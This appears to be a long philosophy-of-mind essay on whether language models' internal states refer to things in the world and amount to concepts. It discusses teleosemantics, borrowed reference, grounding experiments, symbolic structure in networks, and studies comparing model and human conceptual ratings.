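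What a state represents can differ from what it correlates with best. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them much less harm than a missed predator. If wind rustling the grass causes 95 out of 100 alarms and predators cause five, the alarm state correlates better with rustling grass than with predators. It still means "predator", because those five cases explain why the animal has it. In their 2023 preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière use such cases to argue that a state can have a representational function even if it is often wrong.

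A state's function doesn't always settle what the state represents. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, and in its pond these are nearly always flies. Millikan would say that the frog's state represents food, while Karen Neander, another teleosemanticist, would say that it represents something small, dark and moving. A similar dispute arises over what training selects for in a language model.

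### The argument for text-only models

Coelho Mollo and Millière published *The Vector Grounding Problem* in February 2026, almost three years after the preprint. They argue that some internal states of language models can refer to things outside language. They don't claim that such a model understands anything or has a mind.

The argument starts from two conditions for reference taken from teleosemantics. A state must carry information about a thing through some causal connection, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying this information. Selection here includes learning and training as well as evolution.

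The next premise is that text connects a model's states with the world, because the world influenced what people wrote. Even word order carries some information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that Caesar's verbs in "Veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events. The causal chain from an event to a model is long, but people often rely on long chains too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, yet we can talk about it because others have passed on what they know. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a language model is substantially different, because it depends on such intermediaries for everything.

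The remaining premises concern selection. Learning to predict text seems to give an internal state only the function of predicting text. But developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same prompt by criteria such as truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict these rankings. Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers the second model scores highly.

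Suppose a model sometimes answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If raters prefer "Canberra", training strengthens the influence of internal states that carry information about the actual capital. According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, success in this kind of training depends on facts about the world. Training keeps these states because they carry information about Australia, so carrying that information becomes their function. If the model later answers "Sydney" again, it misrepresents the capital, and its mistake is more than a failure to predict the next word.

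In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary of the paper, Wojciech Kryszak asks how this differs from an ordinary industrial controller, whose internal states engineers also tune to guide successful behaviour. A teleosemanticist can accept that the controller's states represent temperature or pressure in a minimal way. Another possible reply is that an engineer decides what each quantity in a controller stands for, whereas nobody assigns content to a direction in a hidden state. But people choose the training objective, so human purposes play a role in both cases.

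If reference depends on history, then oddly, a file produced at random with the same weights as a trained model would have states that refer to nothing, even though it would give the same answers. Donald Davidson illustrated this consequence in 1987 with a creature that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. (An ordinary copy is different, because copying continues the history.) Someone explaining a network's present behaviour may prefer to define a state's function by what it contributes now, as Robert Cummins did for functions in general in 1975. This definition treats the two files alike. But if the contribution is to tasks that users set, then a state's content depends partly on users, which the account was meant to avoid.

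### Facts or raters' beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a more specific objection from within teleosemantics. It argues that the vectors of a model trained only to predict text represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs rather than the world.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 answers and are mistaken about 50. A state that tracks the truth leads to a reward in 950 cases, and one that tracks what raters believe leads to a reward in all 1,000. These figures resemble those for "horse" and "horse or cow on a dark night", so one might expect the same defence to work, namely that a state's content depends on why training kept it rather than on what it correlates with best.

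However, the comparison with prey animals supports the objection. An alarm helps the animal only when there is a predator, so predators explain the benefit. During fine-tuning, the truth affects the reward only through what the raters believe, so a false answer they believe earns as much as a true one. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people believe Canberra is the capital because it is, so the fact still helps explain the reward. This is plausible for simple facts that raters can look up, but much less so for questions they often get wrong.

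The objection is weaker when a proof checker or a program's tests provide the reward, because training then doesn't rely on anyone's opinion. Such feedback can give a model's states functions that don't involve beliefs, but those states would mostly be about programs and formulas rather than horses or cities.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also argues that a system can be competent about the world without representing it. A state that tracks what well-informed people believe about Australia will lead the system to name the right capital almost every time. So even if the objection succeeds, it does not follow that chatbots will give bad answers.

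### Prediction without feedback

In the preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière argued that models without fine-tuning could acquire suitable functions from examples in a prompt, but they later changed their view. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick had given GPT-3 a few colour terms with their RGB codes (numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue), and it produced good codes for other terms. The preprint argued that the examples set a standard that depends on what the colours are like, and that the model acquires the function of meeting that standard for as long as it processes the prompt.

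This is a weak basis for a theory that relies on selection. The weights stay the same while a model reads a prompt, so no state is kept on the grounds that it led to a correct code. The preprint argued in response that learning from a prompt resembles a temporary form of training, but performing a similar computation doesn't give the model's states a history of success and failure.

The second argument in the later version concerns pre-training itself, when a model learns to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière now tentatively suggest that prediction alone can select for internal states that are about the world, in limited domains. Their main example is a model that learns to predict moves in a board game. Tracking the board helps the model predict moves, so training favours states that track it. The experiments on Othello-GPT fit this suggestion, since editing the model's representation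 of the board changed its predicted moves to match.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extends the evidence to seven models, including GPT-2, T5, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. It reports that they learned similar features of the board, with up to 99% accuracy in what it calls unsupervised grounding. This makes it more likely that the board representation results from the task rather than from one network's design.

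The disjunction problem arises even here. The training rewarded only predictions of the next move. Two positions that allow the same moves require the same prediction, so a state might mean "position A" or "position A or B". Vafa and colleagues found that their models did tend to confuse such positions. One teleosemantic explanation is that distinguishing the positions would not have improved the immediate prediction. Distinguishing them might help with later moves, but by then the model can use the list of moves again.

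Othello is also an unusually favourable case. A computer generated many of the training games by choosing legal moves at random, without a physical board or discs. The states track a position in the game, which, like a number, is largely a matter of structure. We would need a further argument to show that predicting sentences about dogs selects for states about dogs rather than for states about what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that their case is strongest in domains with formal rules.

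### Images and bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model can refer without images or a body if it has the right causal connections and training history. They also argue that images and a body would not be enough by themselves. In the preprint, they imagine an implant called a sensorigraph, which records everything a person perceives and does from birth. Engineers use recordings from millions of people to train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network learns rich connections between words and sights, sounds and movements. But like a language model, it only learns to continue records of other people's lives, so in their view these connections do not guarantee reference.

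Their newer argument about pre-training makes this example less convincing. If a dog walks behind a sofa in the recording, the network must keep track of the hidden dog to predict what happens next. If keeping track of a game board counts as the right kind of history, keeping track of the dog should count too. Training on recordings would offer many more chances than training on text to select for states about ordinary objects, though it would not guarantee reference.

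Attaching a robot to a language model may do little to help the model's internal states refer to things in the world. If the model only translates "pick up the cup" into commands for a separate controller, the robot's movements never affected the training of those states. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer systems more interesting, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which learn from images, language, joint positions and records of movements. Some of these systems' internal states may persist because they help bring about a result in the world, such as a cup ending up on a shelf.

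Whether an internal vector refers to something in the world depends on the training signal. If a robot learns to put a cup on a shelf only by imitating recorded movements, its loss measures how far its movements are from the recorded ones and doesn't directly depend on where the cup ends up. If the robot instead tries the movement itself and receives a reward when a sensor detects the cup on the shelf, the outcome affects training. But the reward comes through a sensor, so the vector could refer to the cup being on the shelf or to whatever triggers the sensor.

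### Borrowed reference

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) accept that language models depend on human text but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models circumvent the grounding problem by using content that people have already grounded.

They compare two ways of getting from a question to an answer. In one, a person consults texts and interprets them. In the other, the person writes a prompt and interprets the model's output. Let h be the person's situation, P_human(h) the set of propositions that an ideal reader could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) the set that the person draws from the output. The model's answer is sound if

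P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

and any proposition in the first set but not in the second is a hallucination. If the texts support "horses eat grass" and "horses can sleep standing up", an answer with only the first of these is incomplete but sound. An answer that adds "horses have horns" is not. The definition also covers ambiguous prompts. Someone who asks for the capital of Georgia may mean the country or the American state, so an output is safe only if it is sound for both.

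In this framework, experience also connects people directly to the world. Models lack this connection, so Floridi and colleagues attribute models' apparent competence to human experience and practices. They also regard hallucinations as intrinsic to the design rather than bugs.

The definition of soundness is useful, but it doesn't settle the question about reference. The human route that serves as the standard also runs through texts and doesn't use the link to experience, as when a person learns about uranium from an encyclopedia. The framework also assigns the interpretation of the model's output to the user from the start, which excludes any meaning the output might have by itself. It remains disputed whether a connection with the world that people have made can count as the model's own.

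Philosophers have long thought that people can borrow reference in this way. In *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke observed that many people believe only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had in fact discovered earlier. These people still refer to Peano when they say "Peano". Kripke explained this by a chain of use. Someone gave Peano his name, others learned it from that person, and each new speaker's use of the name refers to Peano because of its place in the chain.

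Hilary Putnam made a similar point about general words in 1975. He couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his words "elm" and "beech" referred to different trees because other speakers could tell them apart. He also imagined a distant planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they refer to that liquid, not ours.

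Suppose engineers on both planets train a language model on identical texts, with the same random starting values. The two models will have the same weights, but if a model can borrow reference from the people who wrote its training text, "water" refers to a different liquid in each. Borrowed reference would also answer the relabelling objection. "January" would refer to January, not July, because the writers used it for January, even if the relations among the words fit either month.

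Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen applied this tradition to language models in 2024. They argued that a model's inputs may be only strings of text, but these strings have histories, which may be enough for the model's words to refer. If so, even Bender and Koller's octopus would refer to coconuts when it sends the word "coconut", although it couldn't recognise one.

One obstacle to applying Kripke's account to language models is that it requires each speaker to intend to use a name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model has intentions. If you call your pet aardvark "Napoleon" you lack that intention, so you are not talking about the emperor. A weaker requirement might be enough, for example that training pulls the model's use of a word towards people's use and would correct it if it drifted. This would exclude a word that ants accidentally trace in the sand, because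 their path has no connection with anyone's use of the word. But it might also count a parrot trained to say "Napoleon" as referring to the emperor, which not everyone will accept.

Another obstacle is that a person who borrows a word from other speakers usually has some first-hand knowledge to build on. Someone who has never encountered uranium has handled other metals and felt how heavy things can be. On Harnad's view, definitions can pass on the meanings of new words because people have such experience, and a text-only model has none. Kripke's account, in which reference passes from speaker to speaker, doesn't require it, so the two views disagree about whether reference must start from the speaker's own experience.

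Even if borrowing works, it applies most directly to words. A model's word "water" could refer to water because it belongs to a public language, even if the hidden state that produced it refers to nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière want to explain meaningful outputs by meaningful internal states instead. They point out that a photocopied sentence gets its meaning from its author, but a language model mostly produces sentences that nobody has written before. A chain of use could explain what each word in a new sentence refers to, but not why the model combined the words as it did. To explain that, we need to know what the model's internal states contribute.

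### Attention heads that link a scene to a word

Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked for a mechanism inside the network that connects words with a scene. They trained small models from scratch on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts that record conversations with children and describe what is happening. For example, a transcript might describe a mother handing a child a book and record the child asking what it is. Every word had two separate tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech, so the two tokens for "book" began as unrelated as any two different words, and the models had to learn any connection between them.

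In one test, the scene says that a child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model has to predict the next spoken word. In the control condition, the scene mentions a toy instead. Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of the spoken word "book":

G = average of log [P("book" | scene with a book) / P("book" | scene with something else)]

Like pointwise mutual information, G is 0 if the scene makes no difference and positive if the matching scene makes the word more likely. G was averaged over 100 common nouns, each in ten contexts and with the other 99 nouns as controls.

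G rose during training in transformers and Mamba-2 but hardly rose in LSTMs, which can't look up a particular earlier token. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the effect merely reflected how often a word's two tokens occurred near each other. Early in training, these counts predicted G fairly well, but the relationship later weakened while G kept rising. So the models weren't only tracking the raw counts, though they must still have learned the connection from co-occurrence in the transcripts.

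The connection depended on particular attention heads in the middle layers of a 12-layer transformer. Wu and colleagues call a head an aggregate head if at least 30% of its measured influence on the prediction flows from the matching scene token to the position just before the spoken word. They then set the outputs of these heads to zero and measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the correct word's probability:

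| Model and intervention | Surprisal |
|---|---|
| Transcripts: no change | 4.77 |
| Transcripts: random heads removed | 4.76 |
| Transcripts: aggregate heads removed | 5.62 |
| Images: no change | 7.69 |
| Images: random heads removed | 7.87 |
| Images: aggregate heads removed | 8.40 |

In the transcript model, removing about seven aggregate heads cut the typical probability of the right word by more than half (assuming natural logarithms), while removing as many random heads had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the link. Even before any heads were removed, the model's surprisal of 4.77 corresponded to a probability of less than 1% for the right word.

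The obvious objection is that both ends of the link are tokens. The scene in the transcripts is also typed text, so the heads connect one kind of word with another, which in Harnad's terms is like going from one dictionary to another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that one can naturally see this experiment as a study of "symbol binding", or how a model connects symbols with one another.

The experiment with images partly answers this. Wu and colleagues replaced the scene descriptions with patch vectors from DINOv2, which learned from images without text, and trained a transformer on dialogues about photographs. As a control, they painted over the object with an image generator. The results were similar but weaker. (The table's image figures use a stricter definition of an aggregate head, with a threshold of 90% of the influence from image to text.) In this experiment, one end of the link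 is a vector that depends on light from a real book, so the word has a causal connection to the book that doesn't pass through anyone's description.

On a teleosemantic account, this is a promising start. The heads carry information about objects in the photograph, the model uses that information, and training strengthened the heads because using it improved the predictions. But the predictions were about what people would say, so if speakers regularly called magazines "books", the same training would favour heads that responded to magazines as they do to books. This sensitivity to usage might be just what a model needs to learn the public word "book", whose meaning depends on how people use it. It is less clear that the heads' states are about books rather than things that people call "book".

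### Combining structure with causal origin

Relations among vectors and causal histories can support each other in fixing reference. Relations don't fix it by themselves, and requiring a causal history for every vector seems demanding. In the example of the months, fixing one word was enough to determine the rest. Similarly, if training or borrowed reference connects one state with January, and the model uses the order of the states to answer questions about the order of the months, the remaining states could get their referents from their places in the order.

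Structure can also extend reference to new cases. Suppose a model has suitable connections between two of its states and the colours blue and green, and uses distances between colour vectors to compare shades. A state halfway between the two could then represent the shade halfway between the colours, even if no text named that shade. In the preprint, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that matching structures can contribute to reference in this way if causal and historical relations complement them. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* likewise requires that a correspondence help explain the system's success at a task, and presents the models' confinement to text as a challenge to meeting this requirement.

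On such a view, whether a language model refers depends on the subject. The connections may be good for chess positions, where prediction depends closely on the state of the game, and for capital cities, which raters can easily check. They may be poor for the symptoms of a rare disease, if the raters were not doctors and rewarded whatever sounded right. For each subject, we would have to ask what information the states carry, whether the model uses it, and why training kept those states.

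In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that many current systems combine a language model with search, stored notes and other tools, so it is unclear which part has the content. When such a system looks up a train time, writes it down and later uses it to plan a journey, the record of the time may belong to the system as a whole rather than to the model. They also suggest that different components may need different accounts of how they acquire content.

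A vector's content also need not match any human category. For example, training might favour an internal state that tracks claims raters tend to accept without checking. Such a state could carry information, affect the output and sometimes be wrong, so it could refer to something in the world for which we have no word. A probe labelled "true" might detect this state instead of truth and still be highly accurate, and we would notice the mistake only when a claim was false but easy to believe.

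## What it takes for a representation to be a concept

If a direction in a model's hidden states signals "dog", and training gave it the function of doing so, then on a teleosemantic account it refers to dogs. A smoke alarm's circuit might refer to smoke in the same minimal way, but nobody thinks the alarm has the concept of smoke. It can't represent that there was no smoke yesterday, or work out that there may be a fire. To be a concept, a representation of dogs has to combine with other representations, as in "the dog is asleep" or "no dogs are reptiles", and the system has to be able to draw conclusions from the combinations. Some psychologists add that a concept of dogs must draw on how dogs look, sound and feel.

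### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans gave the classic statement of the demand for recombination in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Under his generality constraint, if you can think that a is F, you must also be able to think that a is G, for any property G you have a conception of, and that b is F, for any b you can think about. Someone who can think "Rex is asleep" and "Tom is hungry" must also be able to think "Rex is hungry" and "Tom is asleep". Twenty abilities, one for each of ten individuals and ten properties, are enough for 100 thoughts, and an eleventh property adds ten more.

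Evans exempted nonsensical combinations of concepts, such as "Tuesday is asleep", from his Generality Constraint. He also treated the constraint as a claim about a thinker's abilities, which need not correspond to separate symbols in the brain.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that mental representations must have a language-like structure. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, which they called the systematicity of thought. To explain it, they proposed that the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, as the two sentences do, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement. This would also explain why people can infer A from "A and B" whatever A and B are about. They argued that a neural network, by contrast, could just as well learn one of the two thoughts without the other. They concluded that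 networks without language-like structure can't explain why thought is systematic, while networks that have it are only a way of implementing a symbolic system.

*The Best Game in Town*, a more recent defence of the language of thought by Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, treats it as a matter of degree. They list six properties that they expect to occur together: separable parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, predicates that apply to arguments, logical operators such as "not", use in automatic inference, and abstract content. They accept that maps also have parts that recombine. But moving a tree's symbol on a map changes the represented distance between the tree and everything else, whereas "dog" remains the same part in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A format can have some of the six properties without the others, so there may be no yes-or-no answer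 to whether a network's representations are language-like.

### Who chased whom

If a model represented a sentence by adding up one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" would have the same representation. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky answered Fodor and Pylyshyn with the tensor product, a method that gives the two sentences different representations. Each word (the filler) and each position (the role) has a vector. Multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector gives a table, and the sum of these tables represents the sentence.

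Suppose dogs = (2, 1), cats = (1, 4), subject = (1, 1) and object = (1, −1). If we leave out the verb, "dogs chase cats" becomes:

| | dogs as subject | cats as object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 2, 2 | 1, −1 | 3, 1 |
| Second row | 1, 1 | 4, −4 | 5, −3 |

For "cats chase dogs", the rows of the sum are (3, −1) and (5, 3), so the two sentences now have different representations. To find the subject of the original sentence, we take the dot product of each row of its sum with (1, 1) and divide by 2, the squared length of the role vector. This gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and (5 − 3)/2 = 1, so the subject is (2, 1), the vector for dogs.

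Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that "dogs" isn't a real part of this sum. No row or column of it is (2, 1). In the written sentence "dogs chase cats", the word "dogs" is on the page and can affect a reader, but Fodor and McLaughlin saw no way for a part that exists only in our arithmetic to cause anything. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues likewise complain that tensor products don't preserve the identity of the elements they combine.

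Smolensky and others have since looked for this structure in networks that nobody designed to have it. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approximated a network's vectors with the formula

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

where each fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, ⊗ is the multiplication shown above, and W and b are learned constants. They then put the results of the formula into the network in place of its own vectors. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, they did this at every layer for the part of the prompt that varied from problem to problem. On six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of Python code, the model's average accuracy fell by less than 2.4 percentage points.

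The formula also allows precise edits. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", McCoy and colleagues subtracted the term for "polite" describing the object and added the term for "polite" describing the subject. GPT-OSS then responded as if the economists had been polite. Moving an adjective like this worked 98% of the time, and the average over 31 kinds of edit was about 90%. This is a fairly good answer to Fodor and McLaughlin, because replacing one part with another changes the output as it should, even though the part has no location of its own.

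McCoy and colleagues tested whether the model reuses its representation of "dogs" or has unrelated units for "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object". They withheld certain pairs while fitting the formula. For example, the formula might never receive a list with C in third place. If each pair were a separate unit, the formula could do no better than chance at placing the withheld items, and with three of them it would be right at most one time in six. It usually did much better than chance, both for small networks that rearranged letters and for large language models.

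These pairs had not been withheld from the networks themselves, so the test shows that the vectors are arranged systematically, but not that a model can handle combinations it has never met. The experimenters also chose the roles. When they analysed the vector for the full stop at the end of a complex sentence in seven language models, roles based on word order fitted better than roles based on grammar, so the structure isn't always the one a linguist would propose.

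### Variables in Llama 3

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, traced how a model computes with such roles. They gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 two short sequences and the beginning of a third, all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. After "cup, tree, cup" and "sky, hat, sky", for instance, the model should continue "pen, road" with "pen". Under the ABB pattern, the correct answer would be "road". The words were random, so the model could not rely on associations among them. Psychologists have used similar patterns to argue that seven-month-old infants can learn abstract rules. Llama completed 95% of the sequences correctly.

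Yang and colleagues propose that three groups of attention heads together predict the next word in a sequence. Heads in the early layers convert each word into a variable, A or B, according to which word in the same sequence it repeats. Heads in the middle layers use the earlier sequences to predict which variable comes next. Later heads look up the word that this variable stands for in the current sequence.

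Yang and colleagues tested the early heads with pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles, as "cup" does at the end of "cup, tree, cup" and "tree, cup, cup". Copying the heads' output from one prompt into the other shifted the model towards the answer that fits the first prompt's pattern. Since the word was the same in both, the heads must have passed on its role. When they disabled the most influential heads of any of the three kinds, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. Disabling less influential heads in the same layers had this effect only when almost none were left.

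The variables weren't perfectly abstract, since the heads' output also contained some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models reason better about some subjects than others. People do too, so requiring a concept to work equally well in every combination would rule out human concepts as well.

For Yang and colleagues, the results partly vindicate Fodor and Pylyshyn, because the network reasons abstractly by developing a form of symbol processing. Fodor and Pylyshyn could add that nothing about a network guarantees this. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied when it happens by training small transformers from scratch on similar sequences. They replaced the average vector for one role with the average vector for the other and counted how often the model switched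 to the answer that the other pattern requires:

| Training data | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| 200 examples | about 0% |
| 100,000 examples | 100% |
| 100 different words, two patterns | 5% |
| 100 different words, ten patterns | 95% |

The model with 100 words and two patterns still solved new problems, so no one could have told from its answers alone that it lacked the roles. Its weakness appeared when Li and Webb trained such a model on data in which every word always had the same role, and then reversed the roles. It failed, while models with larger vocabularies succeeded.

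Networks without attention also developed roles if their data were varied enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn were therefore right that a network's design doesn't make it systematic, but calling the result an accident of training understates how reliably varied data produced it. But the small transformers reproduced only the first of Llama's three mechanisms, and it remains unclear what produces the other two.

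### One concept or several copies

If a model has the concept of addition, we would expect it to use the same representation when it adds apples and when it adds bricks. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often produces fractured and entangled representations instead. They call a representation fractured if the information about a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that the network uses in different contexts. They call it entangled if things that should be independent affect one another, as when changing the colour of a person's hair also changes the leaves in the background.

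Kumar and colleagues' main example is a pair of small networks that draw identical-looking skulls. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a single picture shows all of the network's outputs. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing which ones to vary further. Kumar and colleagues trained the second to copy the first one's picture. In the Picbreeder network, symmetry appears in the early layers, and changing a single weight can open or close the mouth while keeping the skull symmetrical. The trained network computes the two sides largely separately, and changing a weight usually distorts the picture.

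The demonstration is striking, but a network that has to reproduce only one picture gains little from representing symmetry in general. A language model has to handle billions of sentences, which puts more pressure on it to reuse what it has learned. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might lead a network to unify its fragments. Something like this happened in Li and Webb's experiments, where models with small vocabularies did develop roles if training continued long after they had solved the task.

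Kumar and colleagues also give examples from large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but gave a total of 10 for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They warn that better coverage in the training data could have hidden the fracture without repairing it. They may be right, but if neither success nor failure is decisive, we have to look inside the model. The small model that used mostly different attention heads to count characters and Go stones is better evidence of a fractured concept than GPT-3's wrong total. Llama's variables are evidence that the same kind of network can also have reusable parts, at least for simple patterns.

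### Ratings of sight, smell and movement

A system could pass all these tests with symbols that have no connection to the senses. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou argues that human concepts do have this connection. According to his theory of perceptual symbol systems, published in 1999, the brain stores traces of its activity when we see, hear or stroke dogs, and thinking about dogs partly reactivates these traces. He calls this reactivation simulation. For a concept like justice, we simulate situations and feelings. In support of such theories, researchers have found that reading action words such as "kick" engages parts of the brain that control movement. Critics reply that this activity could be a consequence of understanding the word rather than part of understanding it. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend a view opposed to Barsalou's, that a symbol can stand for bottles in general without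 encoding any particular shape or colour.

If Barsalou is right, a learner without senses should differ from us most in what it represents about perception and action. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* by having GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate 4,442 English words that people had already rated on 18 dimensions. Seven of these, such as how pleasant a word is, don't directly concern the senses or movement. The other eleven measure how much people experience something through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through actions of five parts of the body. The models received the same instructions as the people.

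The table gives the rank correlations between the models' ratings and the human averages:

| Dimension | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the seven non-sensory dimensions | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Median of the eleven sensory and motor dimensions | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Pleasantness | above 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| How easy something is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Actions of the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

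People don't agree perfectly either, so Xu and colleagues also compared single model runs with single human raters. On most of the emotional dimensions and those for size and excitement, both models agreed with a person at least as well as two people agreed with each other. GPT-4 also did so for sight, touch, taste, internal sensations and actions of the hand or arm. Neither model did for hearing, smell or actions of the leg, torso, head or mouth. The main result, given in the title of the final version published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, is that language models recover "non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts".

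GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, and its improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest on the dimensions closest to sight in the human ratings. The correlation between a dimension's closeness to sight and the size of the improvement was 0.77. When Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis with dimensions unrelated to sight as the reference point, the pattern disappeared or reversed. This suggests that training on images helped, including with touch. But OpenAI had published little about the other differences between the models, and GPT-3.5's score of 0.26 for ease of imagining is so low that the model may have been rating something else. A comparison of two models that differ only in their visual training would be more convincing.

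Ratings are also an indirect test of Barsalou's theory, because you could give the right rating without simulating anything. You can know that people experience flowers mainly by sight and smell without having smelled one.

### What comes to mind

When researchers ask a model for ratings, they tell it which aspects of a word to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (May 2026) instead asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words, as psychologists had asked people to do. In one experiment, they asked for four properties of each of 293 nouns. A language model sorted the answers into four categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. For example, answers for "adventure" might include "jungle" (perception and action), "excitement" (internal states and emotion), "friends" (social) and "journey" (verbal association).

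For each category, Chlapanis and colleagues then measured whether the words that drew many properties of that kind from people also drew many from the model. A model can match people's totals and still do badly on this measure. If people think of sights and sounds for "art" but not for "theory", and a model does the reverse, the total number of sensory properties is the same, but the model has attached them to the wrong words.

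| Experiment | Best model | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | about 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 abstract words | 0.33 | about 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 dimensions | 0.76 | about 0.89 |

All the models listed too many verbal associations and too few feelings and internal states. They resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were better at rating words but not at listing properties. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them but, unlike people, do not use them spontaneously.

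The gap is too large to be an artefact of the sorting, which the manual check hardly changed. Some of the gap in the first experiment could come from language, because the original study used German words and the models received English translations. But the gap was almost the same in the second experiment, which used different words and categories. It is less clear that the gap concerns concepts. Developers train chatbots to be informative, so a model asked about justice may list "law" and "fairness" because such answers earn approval, and leave out feelings as a person writing a dictionary entry would.

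Chlapanis and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to examine the internal activity of two Gemma 3 models (4 and 12 billion parameters). They collected features that became active just before the models produced nouns of a given kind, such as social nouns. For most of the 14 dimensions, the best feature's activity had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with human ratings. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Some features matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did, so a model can contain more of this information than is evident from its answers.

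Picking the best of many features tends to inflate such correlations, but the researchers also intervened on the features. When they held one at a high value in the smaller model, the model listed more properties of the corresponding kind, with an increase of 14.7% for the social feature and 5.3% for the sensory one. The features also responded to words outside their category, and Chlapanis and colleagues don't claim that they amount to human-like representations. A feature that makes a model mention sights and sounds more often might track a topic of conversation rather than anything like a simulated experience.

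### Colour without sight

In the seventeenth century, John Locke described a blind man who claimed that he finally understood what scarlet was, and said it was like the sound of a trumpet. Locke thought that nobody could get the idea of a colour from words. If he was right, a text-only model cannot have a concept of red, however well its vectors reproduce the colour wheel.

Experiments with people born blind suggest that he was partly wrong. In 1978, Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people which colour names stood for similar colours, and the blind participants' answers produced much the same colour circle as the sighted participants' answers. Later studies found more variation among blind people. But judging similarity is only a small part of what people do with a concept, and a person could learn to do it from common phrases.

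Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) tested whether blind people can reason about colour. Their blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. Yet both groups inferred that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to have the same colour than two cars are. Both groups also reasoned this way about objects they had never heard of and gave similar explanations, for instance that the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. So even when the blind participants didn't know a particular object's colour, they could combine "colour" with new things and draw conclusions from it, as the generality constraint and the demand for inference require.

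These abilities don't seem to come only from remembering descriptions. In an earlier study of what people know about how animals look, Kim, Bedny and a colleague found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about colour, even though sighted people found colour easiest to put into words. They agreed much more about size, shape and texture, which blind people seemed to infer from the kind of animal and where it lived.

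Sight affects how people use what they know. In 2007, Andrew Connolly, Lila Gleitman and Sharon Thompson-Schill had people judge the similarity of fruits and vegetables. Colour influenced the judgments of sighted people but not those of people born blind, even the ones who knew the colours. Similarly, the models in the study of 21 models recovered information when asked but didn't use it spontaneously. Few would conclude that a blind person who can reason about the colours of unfamiliar objects lacks the concept of colour. By the same standard, the models' unusual lists are not enough to show that they lack the concept of justice.

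The comparison is limited because a blind person lacks only one sense, while a text-only model lacks all of them. Someone born blind can feel that one surface is rough and another smooth, which gives them a way to understand how a surface can have a property that one sense detects and another doesn't. They also live among people who choose clothes by colour, stop at red lights and correct them if they use a colour word wrongly. So in Harnad's terms, a blind person has something for definitions to build on, which a text-only model lacks.

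Models may also have the opposite strengths. "Bananas are yellow" is easy to learn from text, and a model can repeat it without representing what colours are for. A better test would be to describe an unfamiliar machine with a part painted to warn people of danger, and ask the model whether the same part on another machine is likely to have the same colour. If the answer is yes, an experimenter could edit the model's representation of the paint's purpose from warning to decoration, and check whether the model's confidence in that answer falls.
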